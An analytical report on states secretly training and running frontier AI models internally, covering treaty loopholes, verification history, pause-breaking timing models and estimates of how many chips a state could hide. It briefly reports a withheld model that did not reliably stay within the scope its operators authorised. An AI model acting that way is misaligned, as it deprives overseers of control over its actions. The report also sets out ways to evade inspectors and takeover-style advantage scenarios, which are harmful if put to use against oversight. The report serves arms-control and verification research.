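# The strategic value of a secret frontier AI model that a state uses only internally

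## What a hidden model is and which rules it escapes

A hidden model is a frontier AI model that only a state's own agencies and contractors use, and whose existence or capability the state conceals. Some politicians and researchers want international agreements that forbid or at least limit the most capable models. A state could sign such an agreement, secretly train a forbidden model, and use it in its laboratories, intelligence services and armed forces without offering it to customers. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on what the model can do for the state without public users. The agreement's ability to prevent it would depend on whether it forbids making the model, using it, or giving it to others.

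No such agreement is in force, so the evidence comes from models that companies have built but not released, studies of hypothetical agreements, and the history of secret weapons and arms control.

### From training to release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input (a question, a program, a photograph) into an output. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. Anyone with the weights, the software around them and enough chips can run the model.

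Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, the network receives enormous quantities of text and predicts each next fragment. After each batch, the training program compares the predictions with the real text and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Training takes a great many chips running for a long time. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Acharya and Delaney in AI Frontiers, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion.

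Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. Chips compute an output from each input, and can do so for many copies of the model at once. Running compute, meaning the chips and power needed to use a finished model, determines how many copies can work and how fast. A developer can run a model without outside help the day training ends, and in practice runs unfinished versions well before that.

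Public release means giving outsiders access, which a developer can do in two ways. It can sell access as a service, so the weights stay on its own machines and it can cut a user off. Or it can publish the weights, after which it can't get them back.

The alternative to both is internal use, in which the holder runs the model inside its own organisation and gives customers and the public no access. The fullest treatment is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. It defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Stix and colleagues point out that the internal version may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers see, and that staff can use it for the most valuable work, above all AI research. They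 expected a growing number of systems to be kept internal, some for as long as they are in use. They discuss companies and leave out government projects, remarking only that many of the same concerns would apply. For a state, "the organisation" has to include ministries, armed services and contractors.

### Degrees of concealment

At its deepest, concealment covers the model's existence. Other governments may know about the data centre and believe that it forecasts the weather.

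Alternatively, the state could admit to having a model but hide what it can do, so rivals would know which model to investigate but not how much of a threat it poses. The state might declare a model just under the agreed limit and secretly keep training it, or show inspectors a version that fails the important capability tests.

A state can also acknowledge the model and its abilities but let nobody else use it. Strictly speaking, such a model is closed rather than hidden. Rivals who know about a closed model can protest, prepare defences or start a programme of their own. They can do little about a model whose existence is secret until they notice its effects, and they may attribute those effects to something else.

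### Three kinds of ban

An agreement could ban training, internal use, or release. A training ban forbids creating a model above a stated size or capability. A ban on internal use forbids running such a model, even privately. A release ban forbids only giving it to outsiders. The table compares each rule on its own with the actions a state might take.

| What the state does | Training ban | Ban on internal use | Release ban |
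|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model above the limit | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Keeps an older model, or steals one | Permits, unless the text also covers possession | Permits storage | Permits |
| Runs the model inside its own agencies | Permits | Forbids | Permits |
| Uses the model to help design a successor | Permits, until the successor's training crosses the limit | Forbids | Permits |
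| Sells access or publishes the weights | Permits | Permits, on a narrow reading | Forbids |

A state that trains the world's largest model and gives it only to its signals-intelligence agency complies fully with an agreement that bans only release. It is therefore not a violating state (a party that has trained or kept a model the agreement forbids) and has no breach to conceal. It might still keep the model secret, but for the ordinary reasons that states keep military equipment secret.

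A training ban is different because the state breaks it as soon as the training run crosses the limit, before gaining anything from the model. The state can escape such a rule only by going undetected. But a training ban doesn't cover possession. A state whose model was finished before the agreement took effect, or stolen from another state, has done no forbidden training. Theft is a real possibility. AI Frontiers argued that a rival might well prefer a ready-made American model to the cost of building one, since export controls also restrict the hardware. The same commentary noted that in July 2025 a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A serious training ban would need rules for models that already exist.

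A ban on internal use most directly targets what a hidden model is for, but it is the hardest of the three to draft. The later stages of training consist largely of running the model on tasks, so a ban on all running would also forbid much of training. Developers also have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so an exception for testing seems unavoidable. That exception would be easy to abuse. For example, an agency could run a model on a foreign ministry's software, call it a test, and end up with a list of real flaws in that software.

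Whether a rule covers a hidden model would often depend on what the rule means by "deploy". Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most cases the term could cover more than public or commercial release. If a treaty forbade "deployment" without defining it, one party could therefore read it as a ban on release and another as a ban on all use. "Internal" is ambiguous too. If a private company trains a model and supplies it to a defence ministry, the company has deployed it to a customer, but to other countries it looks like a state using its own tool.

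### What unreleased models already do

Companies have held back capable models for some time, and four cases from 2025 and 2026 give an idea of what such models do while they are withheld.

In the summer of 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-5, in early August, and AI Frontiers noted that the olympiad model would stay internal for months more. Acharya and Delaney treated this as normal, since the models behind the main commercial products all spend months inside the company while staff test and refine them. A company whose model speeds up research also has a growing reason not to sell that help to competitors. They also mention "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on Google's proprietary data and available only to its own engineers.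 It may be closer to a state's hidden model because Google made it for internal use, though nothing suggests that it was ahead of Google's public models.

The second OpenAI case involves far more output. In October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts, all produced by an unreleased model, under the heading *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), listed among them a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, for one special class of objects. It also relayed OpenAI's warning that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of verified theorems. The case shows that a developer can publish a model's results for mathematicians to check without letting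 them query the model. A state could do the same, publishing the results under the names of human scientists, or it could keep the results secret too.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with striking results in finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. Outsiders had access, so this was not internal use, but most people would not call it public release either. The drafters of a release ban would have to decide whether a dozen approved customers count as "the public" and, if a state owns the model, whether an ally's intelligence service does.

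According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. The company reportedly kept the base model, the version that later training stages start from, for further training. The report gives no evidence that the model did useful work in the meantime. But a developer that cancels a release still has the weights, and a release ban would require no more than OpenAI did voluntarily.

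All four cases differ from a state hiding a violation, mostly in the same ways. No agreement forbade these models, so the companies could talk about them, and often wanted to, because a gold medal or a stack of proofs attracts customers, investors and recruits. A company also eventually needs revenue, which gives it a reason to release its models. A violating state doesn't need customers. It can classify the programme and prosecute people who leak, and its agencies have uses for a model that no company has. But it must hide the chips, power supply and staff from foreign intelligence services that are actively searching for them, which OpenAI never had to do. The company cases are therefore decent evidence that a model can do valuable work without release, but almost no evidence on whether a state could keep one secret. They are also a skewed sample, because outsiders only hear of models that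 somebody chose to announce or leak. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in public knowledge of how companies use their models internally, and the gap is presumably wider for states.

### Where the diplomacy stands

Talks between the United States and China could one day produce limits, but so far they have produced none on training, internal use or release. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), use different names for the dialogue. It is the "Super Intelligence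 (SI) Dialogue" in the American text, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited by VOA, thought these modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Both statements promised another exchange in or by November. The leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue; the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions none. According to that report, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two men had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that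 no written statement from the talks included this understanding, so it rests on his word. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" in an NBC interview and added that the two had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported. Three days before Trump and Xi met, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described the incident channel as not yet operational.

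Even if both governments carried all of this out faithfully, most of it would not constrain a hidden model. The military understanding covers who makes a decision, not what a state may own, so a model that drafts a plan of attack for a general to approve complies with it. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing would not cover a model that nobody intends to release. On the incident channel, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on. A secret state programme would fall outside company reporting, and a government that used the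 channel to warn of an accident with its hidden model would reveal the model.

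## When an advantage counts as decisive

A state can have the best AI model without being able to dominate the world, though debates about secret AI programmes often treat the two as nearly the same. Suppose a state's secret model finds more software flaws than any other. At this point, the state only has a model that does better on tests. If its agencies use the flaws to read a rival's diplomatic cables, it gains a useful advantage, but one that states often have over each other. If they can switch off the rival's air defences whenever they choose, and the rival won't notice in time to fix them, the breach has changed the balance of power and counts as a militarily significant violation. The advantage is decisive only if the state can use it to impose its will on the rival before the rival can respond.

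A breach can be blatant and still make little military difference. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one, but the radar would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. Conversely, a hidden model could shift the balance of power without breaching a release ban.

### Nitze's standard

The idea of a militarily significant violation comes from nuclear arms control. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives the traditional American standard, under which a treaty is effectively verifiable if the United States is confident it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls this the Baker-Nitze test. In January 1988, Paul Nitze, Ronald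 Reagan's top arms-control adviser, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range.

*INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze conceded the Soviets could hide some missiles in their vast territory and that no inspection system could rule this out. But he said they could keep a militarily significant force secret only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability". Without flight tests, he argued, Soviet commanders would come to doubt that the missiles worked. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly testified that the Soviets could hide one weapon or several, but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

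This reasoning is less reassuring for a hidden model. The state tests the model every time it runs it, and outsiders can't see these tests, so its owners would not lose confidence in it as they would in an untested missile. Colby's contrast between a few weapons and a force doesn't carry over well either, because a state needs only one hidden copy of the weights. The closest equivalent to the size of a force is the compute used to run the model, so inspectors who could never find the weights might still meet Nitze's standard if they could account for nearly all the chips.

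How much an inspector can safely miss also depends on what capabilities everyone else has. New Paradigms Forum points out that modest errors were tolerable when each superpower had 30,000 warheads, but that the margin for error in today's nonproliferation cases is quite small. A hidden model resembles the Cold War case if rivals have models nearly as good, and the nonproliferation case if they have nothing like it. The test also covers violations that are significant only cumulatively. This matters because a hidden model may contribute through thousands of small improvements, none of which would cause alarm on its own.

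### Iklé's question

Detecting a violation in time achieves little if no one responds. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), that the risk of detection won't deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. His better-known article, "After Detection—What?", appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, and Roberts (2001) quotes and summarises it at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

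Iklé thought a violator might discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction. He expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets, and he suspected that an injured government would often rather protect a promising long-term policy than punish an evasion that had already succeeded. He divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures, such as resuming the banned activity, bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. They deter poorly because the violator gains if it isn't caught and loses nothing if it is. Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never cheated. Iklé argued that they are credible only if the other side is visibly willing to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

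A rival that responds to a hidden model by restarting its own training can compete again, but it starts from behind. It can't recover secrets the violator has already stolen or erase what the violator learned from training the model. It would also have difficulty persuading other states to help. Roberts describes how allies came to distrust American evidence of violations, and notes that states seldom join in enforcement against cheating that doesn't threaten them. Evidence of a model's capability is harder to produce than a photograph of a missile, and a distant country might reasonably think that a secret model in Washington or Beijing doesn't threaten it.

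The agreement can make a victim slower to respond. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* lists a low capability to deny a violator the benefits of cheating as one feature of a worst-case treaty. It also warns that the damage is greater if people don't realise how weak the verification is, because they then neglect other defences. A government that believed no forbidden model existed would have less reason to repair its software quickly.

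### What "decisive" requires

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is an AI or the project that controls one. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction.

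Complete world domination is probably too high a bar for judging an arms agreement. A state that could force its main rival to disarm would have done everything the agreement was supposed to prevent, even if most of the world remained outside its control. On the more modest definition, an advantage is decisive if it is large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals before they can answer. That requires four things:

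- A real capability gap. The model does something important that the rival's people and models can't do, or can't do nearly as fast.
- A way to convert the gap into power. Somebody has to turn software flaws into working access, designs into manufactured weapons, and forecasts into decisions that a minister acts on.
- Enough time to finish the conversion before the rival's countermeasures take effect.
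- No adequate answer from the rival. An answer needn't be an equally good model. The rival might disconnect its networks, bomb the data centre or threaten nuclear retaliation.

The American atomic monopoly after 1945 shows how a huge gap can fall short on the other points. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group led by KatjaGrace (2014) discussed Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs while it built more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third thought a government would refuse a gamble with even odds of supremacy and destruction. These comments are speculation about a war that never happened, so they can't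 establish what the United States could have achieved. Nobody disputed that it alone had the bomb, and the objections were about whether it could have converted that advantage into dominance and how the Soviet Union would have responded.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the same discussion, thought that a very fast change in capability could give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Keeping a model secret provides the surprise but does not by itself produce the rapid change.

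### The claim that survival is at stake

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim about what such a model would mean for other states. It argues that a state that builds a highly capable AI poses "a direct threat to the survival of its peers" whether it keeps or loses control of it. Even a controlled AI would be a threat because superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would speed up all future military innovation.

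Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat their nuclear forces, perhaps by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by intercepting every missile. The claim about survival is most convincing for a strategic monopoly. Under subnuclear dominance, the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, though it may hesitate to do so in response to an attack on its infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues present these weapons as possibilities and give no evidence that any existing model could produce them.

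Their argument is more persuasive as a prediction of how rivals would behave. A government can consider attacking the project without proof that the model can find its submarines. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, rivals can respond without matching the model. But rivals have to know that the project exists and where it is, and they won't know either if it is well hidden.

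### A small lead for a year, a large one for a week

Suppose a state's agencies spend a year using a model six months ahead of anything its rivals have, without being found out. In an ordinary race, the rivals would match it halfway through the year. If they are obeying an agreement that stops them from advancing, the lead lasts all year. That lead would be plainly useful, and using it might amount to a militarily significant violation of the agreement. But it is hard to call the advantage decisive while the rivals keep their armies, their nuclear weapons and models nearly as good, unless the year's work produces something that takes these away, such as a far stronger successor.

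Suppose the model is far ahead, better than human experts at almost everything, but a rival discovers it a week after training ends. A week is too short for anything that needs a factory or a test range, though it may be enough to steal files or plant code in foreign networks. Allan Krass, writing about nuclear verification, held that a successful breakout must stay secret until the state employs its new capability. That makes sense for missiles, but a model remains useful after its discovery. If the rival's only answer is to build its own, the violating state may have years to use the model openly. If the rival can destroy the data centre, the advantage might end within days, unless copies of the weights are running elsewhere.

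The value of the secret can be judged better by comparing the time the state needs to turn its lead into power with the time before the rival's response works. The length of the secret is a fairly poor guide to its value.

### Gan's model of a broken pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to examine this kind of timing between two countries that agree to stop improving their AI. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country would go from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind.

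The follower makes progress in two ways. It does research of its own, and it learns from the leader through algorithmic diffusion, the spread of research ideas from a leading programme to those behind it. In Gan's main case, diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. If the leader stops, diffusion shrinks along with the gap, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. In a simplified version, where its own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it takes to catch up is

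T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. When diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as own research, closing a six-month lead takes 12 months.

Gan then has both countries agree to a 36-month pause, which the follower breaks on the first day without the leader noticing. The follower reaches the leader's frozen frontier at month 12 and passes it. After that it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 0.131 times the pace the leader's would at the same capability and date. Gan's equations and parameter values imply that by month 36 the follower has climbed only about a fifth of the scale.

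At month 36 the leader restarts on schedule. Its stock of chips has grown throughout the pause, and its research capacity, which doubles every year, is eight times what it was. Reaching the top level would have taken 18 months and now takes 3.6. By the same equations, the leader regains first place around month 38 and reaches the top level at month 39.6, well before the follower.

If "decisive" means getting to the top first, this violation fails even though nobody ever detects it. It is decisive only if the violating state can exploit its temporary lead of roughly 26 months, perhaps by coercing the leader or crippling the leader's data centres before the restart. Gan's equations leave out such actions, so in them the leader resumes work unhindered in month 36. Gan makes an assumption about whether a temporary lead is worth having and uses it in a separate part of the analysis, a game in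 which each government decides whether to comply.

That game gives a more hopeful reply to Iklé. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes a timely response, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and restarts the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time, p, satisfies

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which gives a p of about 32%. Restarting is what Iklé would call a restorative measure, and it deters here because the race is costly and dangerous for the violator as well. But at that threshold 68% of attempts would still succeed. The threat also stops working if the race looks too dangerous. When Gan substitutes the risks of the underlying scenario, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a violation during the first six months.

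All these inputs are illustrative. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up and the 18-month climb come from scenario work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to match them. Gan also says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control in the game. In the model, the violating state secretly runs its normal research programme at full strength, but a real covert project would probably have far fewer chips. Month 39.6 is therefore not a forecast. The useful result is that a country can overtake its rival and still lose the race if its own research is slow enough.

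### When the two countries are equals

The follower in Gan's main case is very weak. On its own, it can do only as much research as the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader. That follower catches up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. It takes less than six months because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

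Gan supposes that a breakout becomes decisive once the secret programme has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 6, 12 or 18 months. A lead alone can't be the test, because if the countries are also equal in capability, a violator is ahead from the first day. The table gives the number of months from the start of the secret programme until the violator either catches up or gains a decisive lead. This time is shorter if the programme starts later in the pause, because both countries keep adding chips.

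| Violating country | Starts at once | Starts in month 12 | Starts in month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, slow own research (main case) | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Six months behind, equal compute, no diffusion | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Equal, and only the full 18-month climb is decisive | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

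If the two countries are equal, the earlier result about who finishes first is reversed. A country that starts cheating at once completes the climb in month 18, halfway through the pause, and one that waits until month 24 still finishes before month 31. If the other side keeps to the agreement until month 36, it loses outright, and the violator doesn't need to make clever use of a temporary lead. Timely detection then has to stop the violator from winning, as the follower's slow research did in the main case. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the two countries would agree to pay for enough of it only if they had at least 6.9 months to respond. They never have that long if a six-month lead is decisive, but if it takes a 12-month lead, the agreement can hold until about month 12.

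The verdict on the weak follower also depends on how large a lead counts as decisive. By month 36, its lead is about equal to the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first ten months. That lead would be decisive if the threshold were nine months of progress, but not if it were twelve.

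## How much work a hidden model can do

In Gan's model, computing power largely decides how fast each country advances. It also limits how much work a state can get from a finished model, because it determines how many copies the state can run at once. Two states with identical weights could therefore get very different amounts of work from them. One might search a few programs a week for flaws, while the other searches every program its rival's government uses.

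### Counting the copies

A language model produces text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. For each token, the chips multiply numbers by the model's weights and add up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for any given token, and only these weights, usually called active parameters, count toward the total. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 400 billion (4×10^11) operations per token.

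The number of copies that can run at once is then

copies = (chips × usable operations per second per chip) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a state has hidden 100,000 H100s. An H100 can nominally perform about 10^15 operations per second, but chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume only 10% of this is usable. At 4×10^11 operations per token, each chip then produces 250 tokens per second, and all 100,000 produce 25 million. If each copy of the model works at 50 tokens per second, several times faster than people read, the state can run about 500,000 copies.

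The table varies two of the assumptions and keeps the chips and the speed of each copy the same.

| Case | Usable share of nominal speed | Active weights | Tokens per second per chip | Copies on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 200 billion | 250 | 500,000 |
| Chips used badly | 3% | 200 billion | 75 | 150,000 |
| Chips used well | 30% | 200 billion | 750 | 1,500,000 |
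| Smaller model | 10% | 50 billion | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Larger model | 10% | 1 trillion | 50 | 100,000 |
| Larger model, chips used badly | 3% | 1 trillion | 15 | 30,000 |

An inspector who knew exactly how many chips a state had hidden, but nothing about the model, could misjudge their output by a factor of ten or more.

A copy of the model can work 168 hours a week, compared with an office worker's 40, and while it waits for a program to finish running, the chips can serve another copy. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and someone has to find enough work for them and check the results.

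### What memory takes away

The low usable share is mostly due to memory. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second and can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If each weight takes up one byte and the chip runs a single copy of the model, it does only two operations per weight it reads, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators get around this by running many copies in step, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for all the copies that need it.

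But each copy also needs its own memory. As it processes its context (its instructions, any documents and any text it has written so far), the chips store intermediate results in a key-value cache. They reread this cache for every new token, and it grows with the length of the context.

For example, suppose a model has a trillion weights at one byte each, of which 200 billion are active for any token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need 13 chips. Suppose also that the state runs the model on groups of 32 chips, each group serving 160 copies as in the worked example, and that the cache takes up 0.2 megabytes per token of context, which is plausible for a model designed to keep it small. If each copy generates 50 tokens per second, a group can read about 2.1 terabytes from memory in the time it takes to generate one token for every copy. The weights account for 1 terabyte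 of that, leaving 1.1 for the caches, which is enough for all 160 copies if their contexts average less than about 35,000 tokens.

With contexts of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, each cache takes up 20 gigabytes and the group can serve only 57 copies. The 100,000 chips then run about 180,000 copies instead of 500,000, and fewer in practice, because chips don't sustain their full rated reading speed. Long contexts also require more arithmetic, since the chips compare each new token with all the earlier ones. In a conventional model with 200 billion weights in 100 layers, a context of 100,000 tokens more than doubles the operations per token. Newer designs need less memory and arithmetic, but a state could still run far more copies to translate short messages than to work through a large body of software.

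Differences in memory also make it harder to judge how much work a hidden chip can do. According to *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nvidia's H20 runs models 20% faster than the H100. Nvidia built the H20 to comply with American export limits, and it performs less than a sixth as many operations per second as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster. An agreement that counted chips only by operations per second would therefore treat an H20 as a small fraction of an H100, even though the H20 is better at running a finished model.

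### How the estimate compares with real use

A rate of 250 tokens per second per chip seems about right for short contexts, based on operating data from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In early 2025 it published one day's figures for its V3 and R1 models, which each have 37 billion active weights. It ran them on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The machines generating output averaged about 14,800 tokens per second for every eight chips, or 1,850 per chip. At two operations per weight for each token, that is about 14% of the chip's nominal 10^15 operations per second. At the same percentage, a model with 200 billion active weights would produce about 340 tokens per second per chip.

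DeepSeek's conditions were fairly easy, though. Its contexts averaged about 5,000 tokens, each user received about 20 tokens per second rather than 50, and separate machines processed the users' input. A state that wanted faster copies working on longer documents would get less output from the same chips. Newer hardware would help. *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*, an article on Techstrong.ai, relays reports that Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on Grace Blackwell, a newer Nvidia chip, though it can also run on the previous generation.

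In September 2026 Anthropic reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform, which gives an idea of how many copies of a model a leading developer finds work for. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools. If each agent produced 50 tokens per second, 30,000 of them would need only 6,000 H100s on the assumptions of the worked example, but all 100,000 on those of the table's last row. Anthropic's agents probably spend part of their time waiting for tools, which lowers the number of chips needed, and often have long contexts, which raises it. The count also leaves out any agents on other platforms. Still, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s could probably run at least as many agents as that platform does, and perhaps 17 times as many.

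### A government short of chips

A government may have access to a strong model but too few chips to use it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that American intelligence agencies were short of advanced chips, and that even with immediate funding, their classified cloud networks would be significantly delayed. Former intelligence officials warned that using what the general public uses instead could expose classified information. The White House declined to discuss the shortfall.

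*U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check*, drawing on New York Times reporting, put the secret budget initiative at $9 billion. Much of the money would pay for infrastructure for Grace Blackwell chips, which can't run on standard government systems and need custom installation, liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. For comparison, xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts.

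These agencies are short of secure machines even though their country has the best access to AI chips and they don't have to hide their data centres from treaty inspectors. A state violating the treaty would face the same shortage, since it could hardly run a secret model on a commercial cloud that foreigners also use. Besides building the model, it would have to build classified computing capacity or take chips from other secret work.

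### How many chips a state could hide

In one respect, running a model is easier to hide than training it. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, which is much easier if they are close together, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate at all. A state could split 100,000 chips into about 3,000 groups of 32 and put them in different buildings. The largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The same post cites an estimate that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world, which no government could arrange secretly. The state therefore needs AI chips, and what matters is how many it can hide from inspectors.

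AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, gives detailed estimates of how much work a hidden model can do. It recommends "Plan A", an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. According to the summary in Axios' *First look* (2026), people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The two governments would trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones, and move nearly all chips into data centres that each side could inspect.

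Three numbers from the plan and the discussion around it seem to conflict. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who contributed some text to the plan but is not a listed author, wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two sides could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide. A commenter took 1.5 million as the median estimate for a secret project.

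These figures are based on an AI Futures Project estimate. The project gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both countries acted competently. The table converts these shares into chips, using the scenario's total of 200 million, and into copies of the model, using the worked example's five copies per H100.

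| Estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 2.5 million |
| Median, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 7.5 million |
| High end of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 14 million |
| Everything outside Alexander's 98.5% | 1.5% | 3 million | 15 million |

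Alexander's 1.5% is close to the worst case. He says that the United States could be confident of having "at least" 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, so the expected remainder is smaller. The 1.5 million chips are a middle estimate of what China could divert, and this estimate does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project. The scenario follows one covert project with a third of that amount, or 500,000 chips, which is well within the range. About half of the world's 200 million chips are used for AI research and development, so the covert project has roughly one chip for every 200 used openly for that purpose. The AI Futures Project calculates that at this disadvantage the covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive lead.

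The reliability of the range depends mostly on the inspectors. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare. It would be hard to lose track of one of these. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential verification systems don't exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

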